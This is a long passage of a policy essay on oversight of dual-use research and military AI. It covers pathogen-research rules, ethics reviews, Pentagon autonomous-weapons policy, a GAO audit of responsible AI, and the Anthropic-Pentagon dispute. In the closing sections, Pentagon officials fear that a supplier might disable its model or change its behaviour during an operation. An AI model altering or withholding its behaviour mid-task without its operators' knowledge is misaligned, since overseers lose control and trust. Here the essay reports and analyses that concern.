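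The best-known dispute over the definition concerns coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, which NIH funded through an American organization, EcoHealth Alliance. NIH decided that the framework did not apply because nobody had shown that the bat viruses in the project could infect people. Whatever started the COVID-19 pandemic, the decision shows how much depended on the funding agency officials' first reading of a proposal, since the review panel never saw the project.

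The 2025 order had the opposite effect. NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and was not directly connected to any pathogen.

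### Defense-funded and classified work

The 2012 policy applied to every federal department that funded life sciences research, including the Pentagon. The 2017 framework was narrower in practice because only the health department adopted it. The 2026 policy again covers all funding agencies, their laboratories and their contractors, so a biologist with an Army contract faces the same ban as one with an NIH grant.

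Secret work is harder to assess. The 2026 policy does not exempt classified research or explain how a university committee without clearances would review it. If a project is "critical to national security," the head of an agency can ask for an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days. The national body must publish its recommendations each year but may leave out anything that would compromise security, so outsiders will have trouble telling how many projects, if any, the Pentagon sent it.

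In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a genetically altered strain of anthrax to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. The project was defensive, but another government could easily have mistaken it for weapons research. Making a pathogen resistant to a vaccine was also one of the Fink committee's seven experiments of concern.

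Review can lead an agency to make research secret. Under the 2012 policy, an agency that could not reduce a project's risks in other ways could classify the work or end its funding. Classification might keep dangerous methods from terrorists, but it would also hide the project from the university scientists who had first raised the concern, much as Congress could no longer see parts of TIA.

### Too narrow or too heavy

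One group of critics thinks the older reviews were too weak. A list of 15 agents left out the SARS virus, and a list cannot include a germ that nobody has made yet. Scientists decided whether to report their own projects, even though they wanted the grant and their university earned money from it. NIH both promoted the research and policed it. Other critics objected that the 2017 reviews were largely secret and did not cover research without government money (Zimmer and Mueller 2022).

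The 2024 policy satisfied some of them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter rules, gave it an A minus but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that the 2024 policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments under review and substantially burdens researchers and administrators. Microbiologists' main professional society went further in objecting to the 2026 policy. It told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who thinks the new wording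 could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive."

Both sides have a point, and they are partly describing different periods. For 2012 to 2024, the evidence favors the critics who found the rules too narrow, since three reviews in five years can hardly have burdened virology as a whole. Since 2025, the complaint about overreach has been stronger, because a long pause on tuberculosis research does harm and nobody has published an estimate of the danger it avoided.

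Self-reporting is probably unavoidable, because no agency has enough experts to read every proposal closely. The 2026 policy allows the national body to measure how well self-reporting works by auditing a random sample of up to 25 percent of the statements in which scientists deny doing risky work. If auditors checked 250 of 1,000 such statements and found five wrong, they could estimate that about 15 of the remaining 750 were also wrong. Nobody could make such an estimate under the earlier policies. But the audits are optional, and outsiders would learn little from them unless the national body published the results.

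Most private research is still not covered. The 2026 policy only "strongly" encourages laboratories without federal money to follow it, and according to a footnote, stopping all dangerous work would take a new law. This leaves out a relatively small part of biology, because governments fund so much of the research, but the same gap in AI would leave out most work on frontier models, which companies build mostly with private money.

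### Reviews that reach AI

American universities have ethics boards for research on human subjects, but these rarely help with military uses of AI. A computer scientist who trains a model on public images may have no human subjects. Under federal rules, the boards are also supposed to disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and those effects are the main concern with dual-use research.

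Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. Researchers who apply for funding from Stanford's AI institute describe the harm their project might do to society and how they would reduce it. A panel of professors from several fields reads the statement and may ask for changes. The institute releases the money only after the review is complete, so the panel sees the project before work begins and has some power over it.

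The review's designers, led by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein, published an evaluation of the first year, in which the panel considered 41 proposals. Dual use was among the problems the panel raised most often. In a survey, 58 percent of the researchers who answered said the review had influenced the design of their project, though so few answered that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. All who answered were willing to go through the review again.

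This result is encouraging for an inexpensive procedure, but it relies on researchers' own reports. A scientist might count a new paragraph about risks as a change in design, and the survey could not show whether any project became less useful to a military. The panel also worked with colleagues who had applied for university funding, and a professor who disliked its advice could seek another sponsor that asked fewer questions.

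Germany built a national system after the bird flu dispute. In 2014 the German Ethics Council recommended a law on dangerous biological research and a commission to apply it. The country's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, preferred self-regulation. They set up a joint committee and urged universities and institutes to create local committees for "security-relevant research" in every field, including AI and robotics.

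Dozens of German institutions have set up local committees to review research that poses security risks. Most of these committees see few cases, and some have gone a year or more without one. A researcher, or sometimes a worried colleague, brings a project to the committee, which can recommend changes or advise against the work. The committee generally cannot forbid the work, because the German constitution protects academic freedom. The German Research Foundation (DFG) adds some pressure by requiring applicants to address any serious security risks in their proposals and attach the local committee's opinion on them.

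The German committees can consider an AI project that isn't on any list. But they depend on someone recognizing a problem and asking for advice, and the people most determined to do a risky project have the least reason to ask. A small number of cases is therefore hard to interpret, as it was for the American lists.

About 70 German universities have gone further and adopted "civil clauses," which commit them to peaceful or civilian research. These are closer to MIT's 1969 rule. But in 2024 Bavaria passed a law that bans its universities from adopting such clauses, on the grounds that the armed forces need their help after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Universities may be able to refuse military work only while the government that funds them allows it.

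The European Defence Fund is unusual because it is a military program with its own ethics review. The European Union gave it almost €8 billion for 2021 to 2027 to pay for joint defense research and development. Companies and universities submit an ethics self-assessment with their proposals. Before signing a grant, the European Commission screens the self-assessment with the help of independent experts, and it orders a fuller assessment if the project raises serious questions. The Commission can attach conditions to the grant or reject the proposal.

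The fund's regulation also bars money for lethal autonomous weapons that would allow no "meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack people. It exempts the development of early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

In one respect this is the strongest of the three arrangements, because the screeners work for the Commission, which funds the projects, and act before it pays. But they are not fully external, because the Commission also wants the fund to succeed. The screening applies only to the fund's own projects, so a government can avoid it by paying for the research from its national defense budget, which in the larger member states is many times the fund's yearly spending.

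### A drone-swarm proposal under two kinds of review

Suppose a university team asks the Air Force for $900,000 to coordinate 40 small, unarmed drones. Each drone estimates how quickly it could search the next patch of ground, and the drone with the shortest estimate gets the job. If a drone fails, the others divide its work. The proposal describes a search for earthquake survivors and includes tests in which the team jams the drones' radio links.

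A reviewer using lists modeled on the 2012 policy would first check this project against a list of technologies, which might include armed drones, guided munitions and software that recognizes targets. The project uses none of them, so the review would end within minutes. The reviewer would never get to the second list, of worrying effects, although the project might match two of its entries: letting one person control many more vehicles, and keeping those vehicles working when an enemy interferes.

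The university could drop the first list and keep the second, as the government did for biology in 2026. The swarm would then need a full review, but so would a fleet of warehouse robots with a backup radio link and probably a constellation of weather satellites. The team could also run the same tests but avoid the second entry by writing "unreliable communications" instead of "jamming".

A panel like Stanford's would start from the team's own account of possible harm. A roboticist on the panel might ask how much of the code would have to change before the drones could attack vehicles. The answer could be very little, because the method for dividing up the work would stay the same. A programmer would replace each patch of ground with a vehicle, and the time needed to search the patch with the chance of hitting the vehicle.

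The panel could then ask the team to test against radio failures caused by earthquakes instead of deliberate jamming, delay publishing the coordination code, and return for another review if the Air Force supplied data on military targets. These requests address the actual risk, and a list could not have produced them. But other panels might approve the proposal unchanged or refuse it. The well-informed members of the Pounds panel split in this way over vertical takeoff aircraft, even after weeks of discussion.

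Screeners at the European Defence Fund would probably find the project eligible, because the drones do not select or attack anyone. The screeners could still make human control a condition of the grant.

Universities should use a short, broad list to decide which projects a panel must review, and let the panel judge each one. Military funding, several vehicles and decisions made without an operator would be enough to send this proposal to the panel. The panel should publish its reasons where it can, so that other teams know what to expect and later panels have precedents to follow. This would take more work than a checklist, but a university receives far fewer proposals of this kind than biology grant applications.

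A university panel cannot control how research is used after the grant ends. The government normally acquires broad rights to use software it has paid a university to write, so the Air Force could give the code to a contractor that builds armed drones. The contractor has no ethics panel to satisfy, and the professors may never learn of the new use. Any further check would have to come from the Pentagon's own review of autonomous weapons.

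## The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and AI, and how Congress checks it

If a contractor armed the university's search drones, the Pentagon's own rules would determine who had to approve the new weapon. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, dates from November 2012, and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a revised version in January 2023. The directive requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. It does not ban any type of weapon.

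The Pentagon's review is internal, because the officials who approve the weapons help run the department that wants them. Outside oversight comes mainly through Congress, which can ask what the officials approved, order an audit or write the Pentagon's policies into law.

### Which weapons need approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous, even if the pilot cannot control it after launch.

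| System | Does it need senior review? |
| --- | --- |
| Unarmed search drones | No, the directive leaves out unarmed platforms |
| Armed drones that attack only vehicles an operator has chosen | No, if they cannot pick new targets after losing contact |
| Armed drones that find and attack vehicles on their own | Yes, twice |
| A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | No, the directive exempts this kind of local defense |
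| Equipment that automatically jams enemy radars | No, if it applies no lethal or physical force |
| Software that recommends targets to officers | No, because it is not itself a weapon |

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. Fielding requires a second approval, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, weapons testers and the Pentagon's AI office advises them.

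At the first review, the weapon's sponsors must show that its design leaves room for human judgment over the use of force. The weapon must operate only within the time and area its commander intended, and stop or request instructions if it cannot. The sponsors also need safeguards against failure and tampering, a plan for testing and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they must show that the weapon worked in realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and that its operators have proper training and controls they can understand.

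The first review happens much earlier than DOT&E's assessment, while the weapon is still inexpensive to change. But research can advance a long way before "formal development" begins. A DARPA project could build and even test working software for an autonomous weapon without any of the three officials having to approve it.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need," but not the legal review. A new version of an approved weapon also needs no further review unless its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from the original's. Some such rule is necessary because the three senior officials cannot review every software update. But the directive does not specify how much retraining makes a targeting model substantially different.

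### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

American diplomats have defended the flexible wording in United Nations talks, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. A sailor may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and exercises judgment mainly by deciding when to switch on the ship's automatic gun. An officer flying a drone over a town usually has time to consider each target. The argument is reasonable, but the flexible wording makes the standard very hard to fail. A commander who releases 40 drones over a valley for an hour has exercised judgment once, and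 the reviewing officials could call that appropriate.

The boundary between the two types of weapon is also unclear. Suppose an operator tells the drones to attack "the vehicles on this road." If the operator is looking at four trucks, a person has selected the targets. If the order covers any vehicle that drives along the road in the next hour, the software does most of the selecting, but the sponsors might still avoid senior review by describing the vehicles as a specific group.

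An operator who can stop a weapon may not do so. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. Crews could override the Patriot, but the Defense Science Board later found that the system operated largely automatically and that the military had trained operators to trust its software.

Software that only recommends targets raises the same problem without going to the three officials for review. If it sends one officer 60 recommendations an hour, the officer has an average of a minute for each. A person still selects every target, so a weapon that carries out the attacks can count as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon's best-known AI system, the Maven Smart System, is also advisory. The software company Palantir built the system, which combines intelligence and helps commanders follow a battle. Its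 image software picks out objects for analysts to examine.

### What Congress learns about the reviews

The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many weapons it has reviewed, approved, rejected or excused under the directive. The best public evidence comes from Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief until January 2017, who told the analyst Paul Scharre for a book published in 2018 that nothing close to a lethal autonomous weapon had come before him. The military has invested heavily in autonomous drones since then, so his answer is weak evidence of how busy the reviewers are now.

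Congress has added disclosure requirements in three defense authorization acts. The act for fiscal 2024 required the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 required a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that officials had approved and those that had received waivers. The act for fiscal 2026 also required the Pentagon to notify the committees of waivers.

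These clauses give members of Congress facts they previously had to ask for, but they do not require the Pentagon to wait, as it must before starting a special access program. The committees may learn of a waiver when the weapon is already on its way to the troops. The reports will also be hard to interpret, because a year without waivers might mean that officials had reviewed everything properly, or that program managers had designed their weapons to qualify for an exemption.

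The 2023 review process was still in place in July 2026, when the Arms Control Association described a Senate proposal to make it law. Until Congress passes such a law, the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time, as long as it gives notice.

### The Responsible AI program

Most military AI systems are not autonomous weapons, and for these other systems the Pentagon has relied on its Responsible AI program, which grew out of the ethical principles it adopted in February 2020. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice. They covered governance, troops' trust in the AI they use, safety throughout a product's life, requirements for new systems, cooperation with allies and industry, and staff training.

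The Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to offices across the department. According to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the central AI office writes the guidance, and the armed services and defense agencies carry it out.

The program's rationale was that ethics and speed were compatible, because soldiers would be slow to use software they did not trust, so careful testing would help AI spread through the military. The division in charge of Responsible AI had the job of building trust through testing and monitoring, but also of "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers."

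Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the Pentagon's emphasis with his AI strategy of January 2026. He called for an "AI first" military on a wartime footing, set new timelines for development and told officials to measure AI by its effect on missions. GAO reports that Responsible AI under the strategy is to use models free from "usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military applications. The strategy also made a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it.

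Until then, "responsible" had described how the military should check its own systems. In the strategy, it referred to removing limits that suppliers place on the military, which is almost the opposite. In October the auditors still described the 2020 principles as the basis of the program, so an official writing guidance can now find support for either meaning. But Hegseth also told the AI office to bring existing policies into line with his strategy, which makes it fairly clear that the strategy's meaning takes precedence.

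### The AI office's new superior and new name

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office replaced an earlier AI center in 2022 and reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 the Pentagon made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering, now Emil Michael.

Michael, the research chief, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and the AI office helps advise him on that decision. He is also responsible for getting new technology to the troops quickly. Because he controls both development and safety guidance, he can make sure that one informs the other, which was harder when they belonged to different offices. But when the AI office reported to the deputy secretary, it could take a disagreement with the research chief to his superior. Now that it reports to the research chief, it would have to bypass its own boss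 to do that.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official writing. In response, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office's programs, contracts and partnerships were to continue unchanged. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical machines whose abilities exceed those of people, but the new name does not mark a technical breakthrough.

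Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order did not change existing rules on AI. A law that requires a report on "artificial intelligence" therefore still applies. The redesign of the office's website may matter more to outsiders than the new name. By late November the site named only two leaders, the office's head and his deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source told Vincent that the program's director had left and that several other senior posts were vacant.

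Maven is becoming a formal program with a permanent place in the budget, but the companies that supply it and the troops who use it cannot tell from public information who is responsible for it. Reorganizations often leave such gaps, and this one may soon close. Members of Congress can also ask for names in private.

### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO published its audit of the Responsible AI program on October 14, 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the audit in a report on the fiscal 2025 authorization bill, and the audit took two years.

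The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal, respectively, with military intelligence, mapping and satellite images, and weapons of mass destruction. The projects included software that recognizes targets automatically and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

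| Subject | Answers about the ten projects |
| --- | --- |
| Oversight bodies | Nine components had set them up in their guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
| Requirements for the project | Four said that none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified risks and four had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it and three did not know |

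The answer about requirements is the most serious. In military purchasing, a requirement states what a system has to do, such as recognize trucks at a certain distance. If no requirement mentions reliability in bad weather or a way to switch the system off, the contractor has no duty to provide either and testers have no standard to apply, even if the Pentagon has published ethical principles on a website.

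NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) led its account of the survey answers with the six projects whose teams had identified risks. The four whose teams had found none may be the greater worry, since any AI system used in combat carries some risk and the other six teams had at least looked for it. Some of the projects were still at an early stage, however, and their teams may not have looked for risks yet.

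Two components described obstacles that commitment alone would not remove. The Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, where much of the sensitive work is done. The Air Force said it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models.

GAO warned that the ten projects in its survey do not represent the whole department. AI office officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and they thought the true number was probably higher. Even if the ten projects had been chosen at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

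The answers also come from the officials involved in the projects, and they were more than a year old when the audit appeared. The auditors updated their project summaries only through March 2026. They collected the answers before Hegseth issued his AI strategy, so the survey cannot show whether the strategy changed how project teams work.

### A dormant council and seven empty posts

The auditors' findings about the program's central staff are firmer because they come from the Pentagon's own records and officials. The Responsible AI Working Council, which exists to help the components solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four components had difficulties that the council might have helped with. Joint Staff officials, for example, had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022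 plan. The council now meets again, but it has no charter defining its work or how often it meets, and Bot Mutiny quotes the auditors' warning that it "is at risk of lapsing again."

A 2023 memo authorized ten positions for the Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three. AI office officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. Of the 64 lines of effort from 2022, 29 were still unfinished in April.

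A shortage of staff at headquarters would matter less if the services had their own experts. The 2022 plan directed each component to appoint someone to lead the work, but officials in the survey said they needed more access to people who knew the guidelines. Three staff members can write good guidance for 378 projects but cannot examine each one.

The Pentagon agreed by email with both of the audit's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that it had carried out neither by October 22. That was only eight days after the audit was published, which is too soon to judge whether the Pentagon will follow through.

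### What an audit can compel

Without the audit, the public would probably not have learned that the council had stopped meeting. The Pentagon is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies submit, as GAO noted in a separate review of generative AI, so the auditors had to get even the number of projects from officials.

But the auditors could not make the Pentagon hire anyone, and they had few binding rules to audit against. Alissa Czyz, who directed the work, told NPR that the six tenets come from "a memo," not a department instruction. If a project team ignores them, the auditors can report that it missed a goal, but the team has not broken any law.

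If earlier audits are a guide, the Pentagon will act on some of GAO's recommendations faster than others. After one recommendation, it issued guidance in March 2024 that set up a yearly review of its AI strategy, which satisfied GAO. It partly agreed with another, to define and identify its AI workforce. In August 2024 it promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money, but GAO had received no further information by September 2025. The workforce recommendations were still open in May 2026, as were others on working with outside partners and across offices on AI.

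Two examples are too few to prove a pattern, but they fit the explanation that agencies find it easier to write documents than to hire staff. If so, the Responsible AI council will probably get its charter well before the division gets the seven staff it lacks. The auditors seem to have expected difficulty, since they also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out the older recommendations.

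### What Congress required for 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 passed the House by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists the act's AI clauses. Many create groups that will write frameworks, standards and strategies, and others start pilot programs or protect AI systems from attack. One directs the defense secretary to set up at least one research institute on AI and national security.

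The standard framework for assessing AI models and the steering committee on advanced AI are the two measures most relevant to oversight. Fox News reported that Congress assigned the committee to produce long-range forecasts. Both could help the Pentagon better judge what models can do, which the 2017 JASON study got wrong. But the Pentagon will write the framework and choose the committee's members, so Congress will rely on the department's account of its own work.

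The clearest prohibition in the act's AI clauses bars the department from using models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Officials can check who made a model much more easily than they can check its reliability, and hardly anyone in Congress objects to such a ban.

Both parties also wanted the act to make buying weapons faster. The Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* (2025) opens with the need to "cut red tape" and describes a bill to speed up purchasing as the anchor of the act. A member who proposes a new review for AI therefore has to show colleagues in both parties that it won't bring back the delays.

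### The Senate committee's rules for 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went considerably further with a draft of the fiscal 2027 authorization act that would write the requirement for human judgment, and the directive's review process, into law. The text closely follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days before the committee finished its draft. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

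The draft defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control if it failed. They would also need enough data to know what it was doing. DOT&E would check that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, although the Pentagon wants to cut DOT&E's budget.

The draft also requires the systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their selection of targets. Engineers do not know how to reliably extract a full explanation of a neural network's logic, but the records could include the image, the version of the model, its confidence score, and what the operator did and how quickly. Suppose they showed that officers had approved 990 of 1,000 recommendations, half within four seconds. Very accurate software might explain the high approval rate, but nobody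 can examine an image of a town and weigh the danger to civilians in four seconds, and an auditor could spot that problem without understanding the model.

A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Aviation regulators have long gathered such reports, because near misses are far more common than crashes and reveal many of the same faults. The House may want something similar. A subcommittee draft published by the House Armed Services Committee includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It also includes a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models, as Congress is trying to speed up deployment while also keeping track of failures.

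The Senate draft would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Few people would oppose that, and American policy has kept a person in charge of such decisions for years. AI used earlier in the process is a harder problem. If software wrongly reports incoming missiles, or if it picks the targets for a reply, a president with ten minutes to decide may have little else to go on. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not adopt it. The committee's draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than bills from several other Democrats.

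None of this was law by mid-November. Senate Democrats blocked the authorization bill on July 14 because they opposed the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version 216 to 212 later that month, a far narrower margin than the year before (Carter, *Mike Rogers backs House NDAA as Ndaa passes 216-212*, 2026). On November 12, Democrats were still trying to remove a section on developing weapons technology with Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026).

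The AI clauses are not the main obstacle in either dispute. That could help the clauses survive, because negotiators fighting over Iran and Israel may leave an agreed text alone. But the rules on autonomous weapons could also fail, or shrink to a reporting requirement, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Would binding rules slow the military down?

Hegseth says the Pentagon cannot wait for reviews that take months or years. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, quoted by NPR, he argued that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment," meaning software that does not do quite what its users intend. The war in Ukraine supports part of his case, since both sides have changed their drones and jammers within weeks. A weapon that waits six months for three signatures could be obsolete before troops receive it. Vague rules can also discourage projects they allow. Officials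 who worked on the 2023 revision said they wanted to correct a common belief inside the Pentagon that the directive banned autonomous weapons.

Nobody has shown publicly that the directive's reviews delay weapons. The Pentagon does not publish how many reviews it conducts or how long they take, so its critics cannot show that the reviews catch anything either. The Senate's requirements would cause different amounts of delay. Targeting data storage and an off switch have to be designed into a system but add little delay after that, while a senior review takes time for every new weapon.

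Other critics think the rules are far too weak. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the directive regulates their development. It thinks governments should prohibit those that lack meaningful human control. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, accepts that the military will develop AI and asks Congress to put strong safeguards into the 2027 act. Even the Senate draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and recommends a new command for robotic systems. In September, Hegseth announced a similar command for autonomous warfare.

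The second group has the better argument about law. A secretary who wants speed above all can rewrite a directive, leave seven posts empty and redefine "responsible", and in 2026 Hegseth's Pentagon had done two of the three. Putting the review into a statute would at least force a future secretary to ask Congress before abandoning it. Congress passes an authorization act every year and could correct a bad definition in the next one, which weakens the usual objection that AI changes too quickly for statutes.

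The first group is probably right that more senior signatures are a poor way to control software that changes every month. The Senate's requirement to keep records would do more good, especially if Congress extended it to programs like Maven that only recommend targets. Congress would also have to say who may read the records. If the law gave GAO's cleared auditors access to a sample each year, they could check what the systems and their operators did rather than ask ten officials about their plans.

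## Limits set by AI suppliers: Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, while Congress was still debating rules for autonomous weapons, Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, refused to let the military use its AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain. Google had left a military AI project in 2018 after its employees protested. Both companies could withhold their technology, a power that Congress's auditors lack.

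### How a supplier can limit the military

A supplier can refuse to sell its product or decline to renew a contract. If it does sell, it can write limits into the contract or into a usage policy that the customer accepts. It can also train a model to refuse certain requests, or add software that detects and blocks them.

Usage limits are hard for an AI supplier to enforce on a military network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this problem with Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. Monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the scores or the military's prompts, and it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. It would probably have learned of a Pentagon violation only from a contractor or a newspaper.

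Training can extend a supplier's limits to secret networks, because a model trained to refuse a request will also refuse it there. But the model has to recognize what the user is doing, and a request to find the trucks in an image looks the same whether a person or another program will decide which truck to attack.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out vehicles, buildings and people. Google joined as a subcontractor, and its role became public in March 2018. The company said its software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive" uses. Many employees thought this made little difference, since an analyst who finds a truck in drone video may be choosing it for a strike.

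More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology." About a dozen resigned. On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Gizmodo, which had revealed Google's role, reported her saying that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Her reported remark is good evidence that the protest caused the withdrawal, because she made it when she announced the decision.

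A week later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI principles. Google would not develop AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

The protest changed Google but did not stop Maven. The research moved to other contractors whose employees objected less, among them Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System.

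On February 4, 2025, Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after making them. It did not need anyone's permission to do so. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. That December the Pentagon opened its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

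### From the July 2025 contract to the February refusal

The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy already ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but at that time the Pentagon did not treat either limit as a security risk.

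In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

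On January 9, 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy made the demand general by requiring every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" term. On February 24 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were inconsistent because together they treated Claude as both dangerous and essential.

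Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

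Michael had set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change the model's behavior during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations, that it had become hostile in the press, and that one of its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

The complaint about an approval role had some substance. Michael later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to request them in real time. No commander would want to depend on a supplier answering the phone. The complaint about the operation looks weaker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the complaint to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro,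 and to concerns that Anthropic had raised with Palantir. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use of its technology in the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made the designation under two separate laws, and each sent Anthropic to a different court. It filed both cases on March 9.

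| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies use |
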